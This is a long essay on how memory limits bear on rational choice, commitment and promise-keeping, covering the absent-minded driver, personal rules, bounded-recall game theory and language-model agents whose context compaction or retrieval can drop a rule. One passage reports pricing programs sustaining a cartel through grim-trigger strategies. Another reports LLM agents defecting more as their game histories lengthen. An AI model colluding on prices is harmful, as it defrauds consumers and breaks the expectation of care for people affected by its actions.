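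In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argues that the paradox comes from how the problem is set up, and that decision theorists can and should describe every problem so that no agent unknowingly faces the same choice twice. In his version, the driver becomes two agents with the same interests. Each is equally likely to act first and takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither agent would want to change alone) is for each to continue with probability 2/3.

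Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, object that hardly anyone would see the drive home this way. They add that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It is worth 2, which the real driver can't achieve because he can't be a different agent at each exit. They also reject the claim by Aumann and his colleagues that the driver controls only his present action. Because he will face the same circumstances at the next exit, they see no reason for him to assume that changing his mind now is a single event that tells him nothing about what he will do there.

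They add another version of the problem, in which a computer program works out the rational strategy for the driver, then asks him to type "Y" to follow it or "N" to replace it with a program that continues with some other probability. If the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, the earlier calculation favours "N" by 1.8 to 1.6, even though it seems obvious that a rational person would type "Y".

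Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the mistake is in the probabilities. The same issue arises in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. "Thirders" say that whenever she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since a third of all wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, since she always knew that she would wake. In *The Absentminded Driver* (2008), Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders. A halfer keeps the probabilities he had in the bar (1/3 for the disastrous area, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel), so every plan is worth the same at an exit as it was in the bar.

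However, if the driver divides the probability of each longer trip equally between its two exits, he gives 2/3 to being at the first exit and 1/3 to being there and about to leave. He must then believe that if he is at the first exit, he has a 1/2 chance of leaving, although he is about to use a device that gives him a 1/3 chance. Piccione and Rubinstein also show that someone with such beliefs would accept losing bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he takes a road with one stop or a road with two, and at every stop he can take a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. He would always accept, and he would lose 45 cents a trip on average.

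Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver gains new information when he arrives at an exit, because he learns that he has not already left the highway at the first one. They find that he should continue with a probability of about 0.53, which differs from almost every earlier answer. They accept that this departs from the plan that was best when he was in the bar, and they consider neither judgment irrational.

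| Probability of continuing | How the driver arrives at it | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best plan without chance | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | Best plan with chance | 1.33 |
| 0.53 | Milano and Perea's update at an exit | 1.28 |
| 4/9 | The plan he would never want to revise | 1.19 |
| 1/3 | His first recalculation at an exit | 1.00 |

Everyone in the debate agrees on the last column, but they disagree about what the driver controls at an exit and how he should work out where he is. The payoffs favour keeping to the plan, since he makes one trip and receives one payoff. The figure of 1.6 he calculates on the road is an average over arrivals at exits, so a trip that passes through both exits counts twice. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but still have no firm view on why the reasoning at the exit is wrong.

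### Lapses as evidence

Someone who doubts that she will carry out a decision can turn it into a rule, such as a diet or an exercise regime. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) argue that such rules work because people poorly remember their own motives and feelings. People in their model are unsure how much willpower they have. They remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character by their past conduct.

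A small example shows how this works. Omar has resolved to run every morning. Next week he will decide whether to start training for a marathon, which is worth 10 to him if he sees it through and −10 if he gives up halfway. He will start only if he thinks it more likely than not that he has the willpower, and at present he puts the probability at 60%. This morning he would rather stay in bed, by a margin of 1. Next week he will remember whether he ran, but not how he felt. He thinks that people with willpower skip one run in five and people without it skip three in five. If he stays in bed, his confidence next week will therefore be

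(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 1/3,

and he won't start training. By his present estimate, giving up the marathon costs him 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Staying in bed gains him 1 and costs him 2, so he gets up and runs. Missing one run would hardly affect his fitness, but it would set a precedent.

The rule works only because Omar remembers his lapses but not exactly how tempted he was before them. If he forgot the lapses too, they couldn't discourage him, and if he remembered exactly how tempted he had been this morning, a lapse could teach him little more about his willpower.

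The same mechanism can make a rule too rigid. Suppose Omar has a slightly sprained ankle and, by his own calm judgment, running on it would do him harm worth 1. Next week he will remember staying in bed but not the sprain. If he rests, he will therefore still lose his confidence and miss the marathon, so he runs. *Willpower and personal rules* gives miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as examples of compulsive behaviour that can result from excessively rigid rules. The model shows how someone who reasons well could become this rigid, but it doesn't show that anorexia actually develops this way.

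Omar could write "sprained ankle" in a diary, but next week he might suspect an excuse, because he wrote it on a morning when he wanted to stay in bed. A doctor's note would be better evidence. Bénabou and Tirole find that people's tendency to distort their memories and explanations in their own favour limits how well they can regulate their behaviour. Their model also implies that confidence helps self-control. If Omar had started out only 20% sure of his willpower, then regardless of what he did this morning, he wouldn't have started training, so he would have lost nothing by lapsing. Earlier outside constraints weaken self-control. If a sergeant had made him run every day for years, he could learn little about his willpower from his record.

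Ines had forgotten why she made her rule, so she couldn't tell when to give it up. Omar knows why he made his, but he can't allow himself a reasonable exception because he will forget why he made the exception.

### When later selves distrust each other

Omar trusts his later self to draw sensible conclusions, but an agent can also get stuck in a bad pattern because each of its successive selves expects the others to follow it. Suppose a woman must put her passport in a drawer or a safe, and will later have time to look in only one. The safe is the better place, but she will have forgotten which she chose. If she expects to look in the drawer, she should put the passport there, and if she later thinks she put it there, she should look there. Neither self can do better by changing only its own choice, although both would be better off if both chose the safe.

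She is stuck because she forgets. If she could remember where she had put the passport, she could move it to the safe and count on her later self to look for it there. Piccione and Rubinstein use an abstract example with the same structure to show that, with imperfect recall, a plan may be poor even if no single change would improve it. With perfect recall, checking each choice separately is enough to find the best plan.

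Distrust can also persist through threats. Suppose an agent chooses each day between a good option worth 2, a mediocre one worth 1 and a useless one worth 0, and values each further day at 90% of the day before. Each day's self believes that if any self departs from the mediocre option, all later selves will choose the useless one. Choosing the mediocre option every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while choosing the good one today is worth 2 in total. Each self therefore sticks to the mediocre option, and each is right about what the others will do. If they trusted one another, they could choose the good option every day, which is worth 20.

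This pattern is less convincing than the passport because the threat isn't credible. If someone did choose the good option, tomorrow's self would have to give up a payoff of 2 just to carry out the punishment. The pattern also requires some memory, since later selves need to know whether anyone has broken it. One latch would be enough, but an agent without one couldn't carry out the threat.

A person may escape such traps by thinking of herself as a certain kind of person. A recovering alcoholic who says "I don't drink" does not have to work out each evening how tomorrow's self will respond to tonight's choice. If every self acts on the same self-image, each can rely on the others without predicting them in detail. It is still a conjecture that this works for agents in general. The self-image may also be a bad one. Someone who thinks of herself as a hard worker may stay up late every night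 to prove it and be too tired to get much done.

### Is it irrational to forget?

The standard rule for changing one's beliefs is conditionalization. When you learn something, your new confidence in any claim should equal your earlier confidence in it on the assumption that what you learned is true. Someone who follows this rule never loses a certainty. If she was sure last year what she ate for dinner on an ordinary Tuesday, she should still be sure now. Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle, Reflection, in 1984. On the supposition that you will later be 10% confident of something, you should be 10% confident of it now.

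William Talbott objected to Reflection in 1991 with an example. He has just eaten spaghetti for dinner and is practically certain of it. In a year he will have forgotten, and will know only that he used to have spaghetti about one night in ten, so he will be about 10% confident that he had it that night. Reflection would require him to be about 10% confident now, on the supposition that this will happen, which is absurd when he has just eaten it. His low confidence next year will also violate conditionalization, but it will be sensible given what he still knows.

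Frank Arntzenius argued in 2003 that the problem remains even if the rules describe an ideal thinker who never forgets anything. In his example, a coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, the guardians will replace her memories of the trip with memories of the mountains when she arrives. The coin lands heads and she goes by the mountains, certain of where she is. On arrival her memories are intact, but she knows that she would have the same ones if she had come by sea. Her confidence that the coin landed heads should therefore fall from certainty to 50%, though she has forgotten nothing and made no mistake.

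A companion who remembers the trip could make money from her. In the mountains she would pay him 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads, and on arrival she would sell it back for 50 cents. If she had gone by sea, he could have bought the same kind of ticket from her for a cent and sold it back to her on arrival for 50 cents. She loses 49 cents either way. Some philosophers treat such guaranteed losses as a sign of irrationality, but a bookmaker can also profit from a married couple who disagree about a horse by taking a different bet from each, and that doesn't show that either is irrational.

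Brian Hedden generalised the point in *Time-Slice Rationality* and *Reasons without Persons*, both published in 2015. He holds that what you rationally ought to believe or do now depends only on your present state of mind, so your past beliefs have no special authority over you. In his view, if you know what you used to think, you should treat it as you would the opinion of someone else with the evidence and judgment you had then.

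Hedden has two main arguments against the view that rationality requires you to fit your beliefs to your own past beliefs. The first is that you would have to know which past person was you. Suppose a machine destroys you and produces two exact copies elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is you, but the answer doesn't seem to affect what the copies should think about tomorrow's weather. Hedden also argues that two people with the same present evidence should believe the same things, even if one has forgotten much more than the other, because neither can use information she no longer has.

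On this view, the archivist can decide what to believe about the promise without first settling whether she is the woman who made it. A vivid memory, a contract in the file and a colleague's word are all just evidence. Whether she owes the family anything is a moral question, outside the scope of a theory of rational belief and choice.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that rational belief need not always be proportional to the evidence. He holds that what an agent should believe depends partly on how its beliefs and choices work over time, as well as on its present evidence.

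Hedden's view meets more resistance when applied to intentions. Michael Bratman thinks that a decision should normally settle what you do later. John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), proposes that rationality requires you to still have an intention when the question comes up, unless something, such as reconsidering it, has cancelled it. Suppose a woman owns a piano and can't say whether she would rather have a canoe. She swaps the piano for a canoe. The next day she swaps the canoe for the same piano, which now has a scratch. Each swap was reasonable on its own, but she has ended up with something plainly worse than she started with. Broome could say that she went wrong by dropping her decision without reconsidering it. Hedden has to say that she was never irrational and that her two choices merely turned out badly together, as two people's choices might.

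In this case Broome's explanation seems better, because she can remember yesterday's decision and could easily have kept to it. If she had completely forgotten the first swap, Hedden's would be better, because she would be like someone who inherits a canoe and exchanges it for a piano. An intention can guide a later self only if that self still has it or can find it in a record. The absent-minded driver remembers his plan, so people who think intentions bind later selves can tell him to follow it. Hedden can give him the same advice only if present reasons favour it, for example because the driver sees that he will reason the same way at every exit and that a policy of continuing two times in three has the highest expected value.

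When people criticise someone for forgetting, the fault often came earlier. If the archivist misses the deadline in 2056 because she never wrote it down, she made her mistake in 2026, when she knew the deadline was thirty years away and could easily have recorded it. Hedden can accept this criticism, since it concerns what she should have done given what she knew at the time. If she wrote the date in three places and a fire destroyed them all, she may still have let the family down, but nobody could reasonably call her irrational.

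## Keeping faith with others on a limited memory

Omar's resolution to run concerned only himself. A promise to someone else also depends on what that person remembers, since one reason to keep your word is that they may treat you worse if you break it. Forgetting can weaken that reason, and game theorists have shown that it sometimes makes cooperation harder. They have also shown that it can make cooperation easier.

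Suppose the archivist and a museum curator each ask to borrow something from the other every month, and each must answer before knowing the other's answer. Both get 3 points if both lend, and 1 if both refuse. If only one lends, the lender gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in any single month each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both lend than if both refuse. Game theorists call lending "cooperating" and refusing "defecting".

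Later months can change the calculation. A player who follows grim trigger cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. If the curator does this, the archivist gains 1 in the month she first refuses and loses 2 in every later month, compared with continuing to lend. If she values each month at a fraction *δ* of the month before, refusing from now on is worth 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), and lending is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Lending is at least as good if *δ* is 1/3 or more.

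### What one month of memory can do

A finite automaton needs only two states to follow grim trigger, one for before the offence and one for after it. But if the curator can recall only a fixed number of the archivist's latest moves, and none of the curator's own, the curator cannot follow grim trigger however large that number is, because the curator will forget the archivist's refusal once she has lent for long enough.

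If he also remembers his own moves, one month of memory is enough. He can follow the rule "lend if we both lent last month, and otherwise refuse". After her offence he refuses, and every month after that he refuses again because he remembers refusing the month before.

Game theorists use both kinds of window. In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) let players remember only the other player's moves. Neyman notes that Ehud Kalai and William Stanford, and Ehud Lehrer, let players remember their own moves as well. Aumann and Sorin point out that holding a grudge is easy for players who remember their own moves and impossible for those who don't.

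Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation without a permanent grudge. A player lends in the first month and then copies the other's last move, so he needs to remember only what the other player did the month before. If the archivist refuses once, the curator refuses the next month, and she has to lend to him that month for nothing in return to restore cooperation. She gets 4 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. In this game, tit-for-tat deters her at the same values of *δ* as grim trigger. Aumann and Sorin recount that in 1978 Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with Jonathan Cave's help, studied players who could react only to the other's previous move. Such a player has eight strategies (two opening moves, times two replies to cooperation, times two replies to defection). They eliminated any strategy that never did better than some alternative and sometimes did worse, and repeated this until only tit-for-tat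 remained.

Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, describe a more forgiving rule for two players. Each player cooperates if the last *L* rounds were all mutual cooperation or all mutual punishment, and otherwise punishes. With *L* = 1, the curator lends if he and the archivist did the same thing last month. After an offence, both refuse for one month and then lend again. By offending, the archivist would get 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, so the rule deters her if *δ* is more than 1/2.

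All three rules need only one month of memory, but they cope very differently with mistakes. Suppose each player accidentally does the opposite of what he or she intended once in a hundred months. If both follow the same rule, they grant the following share of requests in the long run:

| Rule | What the player has to recall | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both players' last moves | 1.5% |
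| Tit-for-tat | The other player's last move | 50% |
| One month of punishment | Both players' last moves | 97% |

Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends the lending, and it resumes only if both parties lend by mistake in the same month. Under tit-for-tat, a mistake makes the parties take turns refusing until one of them makes another mistake.

### Too small to wait for the end

Suppose everyone knows that the museum will close after *T* months. In the last month, neither player can be punished later for refusing to lend, so both refuse. Nothing they do in the month before can change that, so they refuse then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so players who can follow any strategy never lend to each other in equilibrium.

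Suppose two automata with no clock take their place, each with at least two states but fewer than *T*, and both follow grim trigger. Either can gain only by lending for *T* − 1 months and refusing in the last, when it is too late for punishment. But that takes *T* states, for the same reason that meeting a deadline on day *T* does. A machine with *T* − 1 states could refuse one month earlier, but it would gain 1 in that month and lose 2 in the last. So neither can improve by switching to another machine of the permitted size, and they lend to each other until the museum closes.

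Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that cooperation can survive even when the machines are large enough to count the months. For any whole number *k*, if *T* is large enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, some equilibrium has an average payoff within 1/*k* of full cooperation. In this equilibrium, the players choose their machines at random. In constructions of this kind, each machine has to reproduce a long arbitrary pattern of moves or face punishment, and the states that store the pattern can't be used to count months. A later theorem, in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, limits the size of only one of the two machines in this way, as long as both have at least as many states as there are rounds.

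Neyman also gives the converse. If both machines are exponentially large in *T*, the equilibria are the same as for players with no limit, and both defect throughout. Machines that large don't need much storage. Aumann and Sorin illustrate cooperation between large machines with a million states for 100 rounds, which takes 20 bits. A machine with 2¹⁰⁰ states could record every move the other player made in those 100 rounds using 100 bits, about as much as a dozen letters of text. Any telephone therefore has room for the strategies that destroy cooperation. Cooperation would also fail if the machines had a calendar, since they would no longer have to count rounds. Neyman's theorem therefore applies better to agents that keep to simple strategies despite having plenty of storage than to agents that are short of it.

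### Safe to experiment

In Neyman's game, a limit on memory makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium. Aumann and Sorin looked for conditions under which self-interest leads players to cooperate. They studied games with common interests, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. For example, two colleagues can each use the old catalogue or the new one. They get 2 each if both use the new one, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. They can still get stuck with the old one, because a colleague who switches alone gets nothing.

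Aumann and Sorin then assume that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a simple machine that remembers only a limited number of the other player's recent moves. The possible machines include those that always make the same move. They prove that if the game is long enough and this chance is small enough, every equilibrium without randomization comes close to the best outcome. If the colleagues were stuck, one of them could use the new catalogue every day, as a machine that always makes the same move might. The other would conclude that he was facing a machine, try a few moves to find out which kind, and then switch to the new catalogue himself.

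The second player can safely experiment only if the machine will eventually forget his moves. In Aumann and Sorin's counterexample, some machines make an inviting move, but if the other player ever accepts, they switch permanently to a move that leaves both with nothing. If such machines are likely enough among the possible ones, neither player will risk accepting an invitation, and both can stay at the second-best outcome forever. Restricting the machines to a small size doesn't help, because a machine like this needs only two states, whereas one that recalls the other player's last 100 moves may need 2¹⁰⁰.

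The theorem does not cover the lending game, where each player most prefers to refuse while the other lends. It also fails if the players randomize, or if the machines can see their own moves. It can fail with three players too, because two of them can use each other's moves to remember a grudge against the third.

### Enforcing a bargain with a short window

The folk theorem is the standard result where interests conflict. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to. In the lending game it is 1, since the archivist can always refuse. By this theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs above everyone's floor can be an equilibrium, including unfair ones. For example, the archivist could lend every month while the curator lent only every other month, which would give her 1.5 on average and him 3.5.

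Mailath and Olszewski proved a version of the theorem for players with bounded windows. They use an example in which players take turns to show that the difficulty is enforcement. Suppose the archivist lends in one month and the curator in the next, and both can see only the last three months. If the curator misses her turn, both should refuse to lend for two more months before the turns begin again.

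1. After a full punishment, they start taking turns again. Two months later, their window shows a month in which both refused, a month in which she lent and a month in which he lent. They should obviously carry on.
2. Now suppose she misses her turn and then, instead of serving out the punishment, lends in the next month. If he lends in the month after that, the window shows exactly the same three months.

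The players remember only a window of recent rounds, so they can't tell a finished punishment from one they have cut short. He would rather go back to taking turns than keep refusing, so he acts as if the punishment were finished. She can predict this, so the punishment no longer deters her.

The remedy in Mailath and Olszewski's general theorem relies on the calendar. The players can set aside certain dates, such as every twelfth month, when their moves announce whether to follow the agreed pattern or to punish. They then need to look back only as far as the last announcement. *Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) showed that in games with a rich enough choice of moves, patient players can manage without the calendar and recall only one period, because a single move can encode the entire history. For example, a shop that charges £10.37 could use the pence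 to record past price wars. Two-player games also require a common punishment, and the paper gives examples of equilibrium payoffs that players with one-period memory cannot achieve. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2016) later removed the need for rich moves in *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, proving that patient players with finite windows can come as close as they like to any bargain above the floor without using dates, shared coin tosses or messages.

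The players in such a bargain keep faith with each other, but not necessarily with anyone else. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) studies pricing programs that respond only to the last period's prices. One period of memory is enough to play grim trigger, and so to sustain a cartel.

These theorems assume that everyone sees what everyone else did, perfectly or almost perfectly. Mailath and Olszewski cite work by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota on prisoner's dilemmas in which players see only an unreliable public signal of each other's moves. In some of these games, if the players always act alike, bounded recall allows only one equilibrium payoff, while unlimited recall allows more. But bounded recall helps when the players' records of events differ slightly. If the archivist's log shows a refusal in 2031 and the curator's doesn't, players with unlimited memory may disagree forever about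 whether they are at war. With a twelve-month window, the disputed entry drops out within a year.

Companies forget too, when staff leave or files go missing. In *Cooperation in Games with Forgetfulness*, Thomadsen and Bhardwaj find that forgetting makes it harder to punish those who break an agreement. Under some conditions, though, it makes very severe punishments credible, even ones that leave a player with less than she could normally guarantee herself. It can also make cheating harder. For instance, a firm that has lost track of how long a price war has lasted can't choose the best moment to dodge it.

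### When one side remembers more

An agent with a large memory might also exploit one with a small memory. Elchanan Ben-Porath studied this in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, one player hides a coin in her left or right hand, and the other guesses which hand. The hider can expect to break even by choosing at random.

Now suppose she has to pick a machine with *m* states at the start and leave it to play for her. A guesser with a far larger machine can try one pattern after another until one fits, and then win every round. Neyman's survey shows that this works if the guesser has somewhat more than 2^*m* states. Ben-Porath proved that if the guesser's number of states grows more slowly than any exponential of *m*, she can still break even in the long run by drawing a random cycle of moves at the start. A machine with 1,000 states needs only 10 bits of memory, but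 the guesser would need more than 1,000 bits to exploit it.

Lehrer proved a similar result for recall windows. A player who sees her own last 20 moves can follow a pattern that takes about a million rounds to repeat, so her opponent would have to look back about that far to see the repetition. A moderately better memory therefore helps little against one opponent.

A longer memory can protect a player against two opponents. Consider a game in which she loses 1 whenever all three players pick the same side, left or right. If the opponents choose independently, they can make her lose a quarter of the time, but if they coordinate in a way she can't predict, they can make her lose half the time. They can sometimes coordinate through the play itself, because she no longer remembers enough to see the pattern. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*,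 prove that the possible coordination is at most proportional to the length of the opponents' memory divided by the length of hers. A memory many times as long as theirs therefore protects her, but an earlier result by Peretz shows that in some games ten times as long is not enough.

In games like these, having a much smaller memory lowers a player's floor only if that floor depends on her being unpredictable. When her floor drops, she may have to accept a worse bargain. In the lending game, by contrast, the archivist can get at least 1 by always refusing, which takes one state and works against any opponent.

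### Language models with longer windows

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of longer windows by having copies of the same language model play each other for up to 500 rounds. After each round, they told the models that the game would very probably continue. They tested seven models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

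In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated between 3% and 82% of the time with no history, but every model cooperated at least 99% of the time when given one round of history. Five of the seven kept this up with a window of 80 rounds. However, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, cooperated 92% of the time with a window of two rounds and 21% with a window of 80. Across all four games, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

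The content of the history mattered more than its length. In a game about trust, Liu and colleagues kept the window at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered in all five models they tested. When they paired a player that saw two rounds with one that saw 80, the player with the longer memory cooperated less. Written reasoning often reduced cooperation further, partly because the models used it to list past defections. In the game where reasoning had the largest effect on Llama-3.3-70B, the model, with a window of 80, always cooperated when it answered directly but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first.

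A longer window does not force this decline. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) points out that a player can always ignore the older part of a long window, so any equilibrium payoffs available with short windows remain available with longer ones. But players may settle into a different equilibrium, and *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyses how the length of recall affects which equilibrium players reach as they learn.

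Liu and colleagues suspect that the models which stopped cooperating had stopped looking ahead. They trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a single game. With a window of 80, its cooperation rose in all four games, including from 35% to 100% in the trust game. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. Kang (2026) offers better support in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, showing that agents which only predict the other's next move and respond to it end up in an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Even if they remember everything, agents have to weigh what will happen in later rounds to sustain cooperation.

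The models' dispositions also matter. Hishiki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, had agents based on Google's Gemini play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation collapsed under long memory when the agents were assigned a mixture of personalities, but agents without assigned personalities mostly kept cooperating. In both cases the agents described their past more negatively as their memory grew. Liu and colleagues used open models of modest size, so stronger systems may behave differently. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which very long memory reduced cooperation among people.

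### Promises outside the game

The archivist's dealings with the family that owns the diary differ from her dealings with the curator. The family can't see whether she has let someone make a secret copy, so a longer memory wouldn't help them catch her. She also hands over the diary only once, so if she keeps it, the family has no later round in which to punish her, though other families might hear of it and stop trusting the archive.

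Long intervals weaken the threat even when there is another round. If the archive dealt with the family once every thirty years, and the archivist valued each year 5% less than the one before, the next deal would count for only 21% as much as the present one. That is below the one-third required for grim trigger to work with the lending game's payoffs.

The player need not be one person. If the archivist retires, her successor inherits the curator's goodwill or his grudge, and has the same reasons to lend. The equilibrium can therefore outlast the people who began it, without their successors having to remember or feel bound by anything they said. But anyone who lends only for fear of losing future loans will stop when the museum is about to close, whereas most people would expect a promise to hold even then.

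The recall windows in these games also leave out players forgetting their own rules, which matters a great deal for promises. A curator with a one-month window forgets last spring's loans but, unlike a real curator, can never forget his rule about lending, because it is built in, like the ban in the one-state machine.

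## Language-model agents

Unlike the curator in those games, a language-model agent can forget its own rules, because it keeps most of them in the same text as its record of events.

A language-model agent combines a language model, which reads a text and writes a continuation, with a program called the harness. The harness sends the text to the model, carries out any action the model writes (such as searching a catalogue or sending an email), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, reports that the harness, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

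Engineers can copy everything a language-model agent stores, delete one item and run the agent again from the same point, which nobody could do with K.C.

### One long job

Suppose the archive has an agent catalogue 4,000 letters and answer readers' requests, including requests to copy the diary. Its opening instructions contain the ban on copying and the deadline in 2056. On the second day, the head of the archive sends a message adding the third promise, to write to the family if another volume turns up.

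The agent's general knowledge and habits come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) points out that nothing a user says during a conversation changes the weights. They may make the agent generally reluctant to pass on private papers in later conversations, but they hold nothing about this diary. The same weights can also be used in thousands of other conversations at once. In an automaton's terms, the state is in the text, and the weights are part of the rules for acting and for moving between states.

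A model can read only a limited span of text in one call, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness has to send the instructions and the transcript again at each call because the model retains nothing from the previous one. As long as the transcript fits in the window, the agent has a complete record of the job, including its own moves. Windows are large compared with the memory that promises require. If each token is one of 100,000 possibilities, a window of 30,000 tokens holds about 500,000 bits, while the archivist's three promises took 15 bits.

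When the transcript gets long, the harness compacts it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual procedure: the agent pauses, a language model writes a summary that replaces the transcript, and the agent resumes. Harnesses often do this well before the window is full, because models tend to do worse with very long texts. *RECAP* (2026) prints its instruction, which is to write "a handoff summary for another agent" that covers progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. Afterwards the window holds only the original task, the new summary, and the latest action with its result, so even the previous summary is gone. In the archive, the ban and the deadline would be kept word for word because they were in the original instructions, but the promise to write to the family would be kept only if the summary included it.

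An agent can also save notes to files and look them up later. Most commonly, the harness finds stored passages that resemble the current question and adds them to the window. If the family chooses a different library in 2030 and the agent finds only the old note, it will send the diary to the wrong place. Logan (2026), in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argues that lookups never change such a store, so it may keep returning facts that someone has since corrected. He compared it with his store, which gives more weight to recent and frequently used entries, in 40 scenarios that each introduced a fact and then corrected it. His store won 38, lost one and tied one. This is early evidence, because he was testing his own system and used the language model GPT-4o as judge.

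After a weekend, the harness starts a new session. The context window contains only the instructions and whatever the agent retrieves from its files, so the agent is like an Otto who has his notebook but no biological memory of the job.

The four positions would describe these steps roughly as follows:

| Step | Linked memories | No recall needed | Plans and narratives | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
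| Another call, with room in the window | Same agent | Same, if the weights are the agent | Same agent | The record grows by one step |
| Compaction | Same, by a thinner link | Same, on that assumption | Same, if the summary keeps the aims and reasons | Many different pasts now lead to one state |
| Retrieval of a note | A lost link returns | Same, on that assumption | The plan resumes, if the note explains it | A stored difference can affect action again |
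| New session with the files | Same, by a chain through the files | Same, on that assumption | Same, if it takes up the old plans | Only differences in the files remain |
| New session without them | A different agent | Same, on that assumption | A different agent | Back to the starting state |

The memory column assumes that any reliable cause can connect an agent's earlier and later states. The stricter view, which requires the normal cause, is hard to apply to a language model because the model can access its past only by reading.

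The "no recall needed" column is the least secure. An animalist has no organism to follow, and none of these steps shows any sign of a minimal self. The obvious substitute is the model's weights, which stay the same throughout and need no stored past, but the agent cataloguing letters would then also be the agent helping a stranger with a wedding speech at the same moment.

The files make division, the case of the transplanted half-brains, an everyday event. If the harness opens two sessions on Monday from the same files, both have equally good links to Friday's session. On a theory that rules out branching, neither is Friday's agent. Division also creates a practical problem, because if a second volume turns up and the sessions don't share a record of what they have done, the family may get two letters.

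### Weights, conversation or character

People who chat with a language model often feel that they are talking to someone. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that this someone is at least a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that it is a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory. He rejects the abstract model as a candidate because it is in too many conversations at once, and the particular hardware because different machines can answer consecutive messages in the same conversation. He compares this to *Severance*, a television series about employees who undergo a procedure that keeps them from remembering home while at work, or work while at home.

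This is close to the memory view, with a transcript in place of recollections. Its answer is clear for a single conversation but less clear for the archive, where a job runs through many sessions joined only by files. Whether the thread continues there depends on whether a file that the agent reads each morning is part of its memory. Someone who accepts what Chalmers and Andy Clark said about Otto has reason to think it is.

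Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds these concepts useful but objects that they focus on mechanics and leave out phenomenology, meaning what the interaction or the entity is like from the inside. The objection is fair if the question is whether such an entity has a sense of continuity, but it matters less if the question is whether it persists.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes the conversation view as its starting point and argues that evidence from inside the models complicates it. Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that go with particular personas, such as the helpful assistant. In one conversation the paper discusses, the activity drifted from the region for the assistant to a region for a persona called Aura. The paper considers two ways to count minds in such a case:

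- On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation that stays within one persona region. The conversation with Aura therefore contained two minds, one after the other.
- On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce a given persona. Aura is then one mind wherever she appears, including in conversations that share no memory.

*Where is the Mind?* argues only that neither view is easy to dismiss. Both have awkward results for promises. Suppose the assistant promises to send a user a report and the conversation then drifts to Aura. On the instance-persona view, the one who promised is gone, though the promise remains in the transcript. On the model-persona view, Aura may owe things to hundreds of people whose conversations she cannot consult. A user who wants the report will probably prefer Chalmers's view, because it keeps the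 promise and the one who owes it in the same thread. But a user whose considerate assistant turns spiteful has lost something real, much like the relatives who said that a patient was no longer herself.

One could also identify the agent with the character its words portray. Several copies of a model could then take turns producing the character's lines, as other writers can continue a detective's stories after the original author dies. The agent could have a very long persistence horizon on this view, but whether the character in tomorrow's session is the same one would be largely a matter of interpretation.

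### Knowing the rule and having it in view

Suppose someone tests the archive's agent by asking whether readers may copy the diary. The word "copy" causes the harness to retrieve the ban, and the agent answers correctly. The next day a reader writes, "Could you send me page 12?" The harness retrieves the catalogue entry and the reader's address but not the ban, so the agent sends the page.

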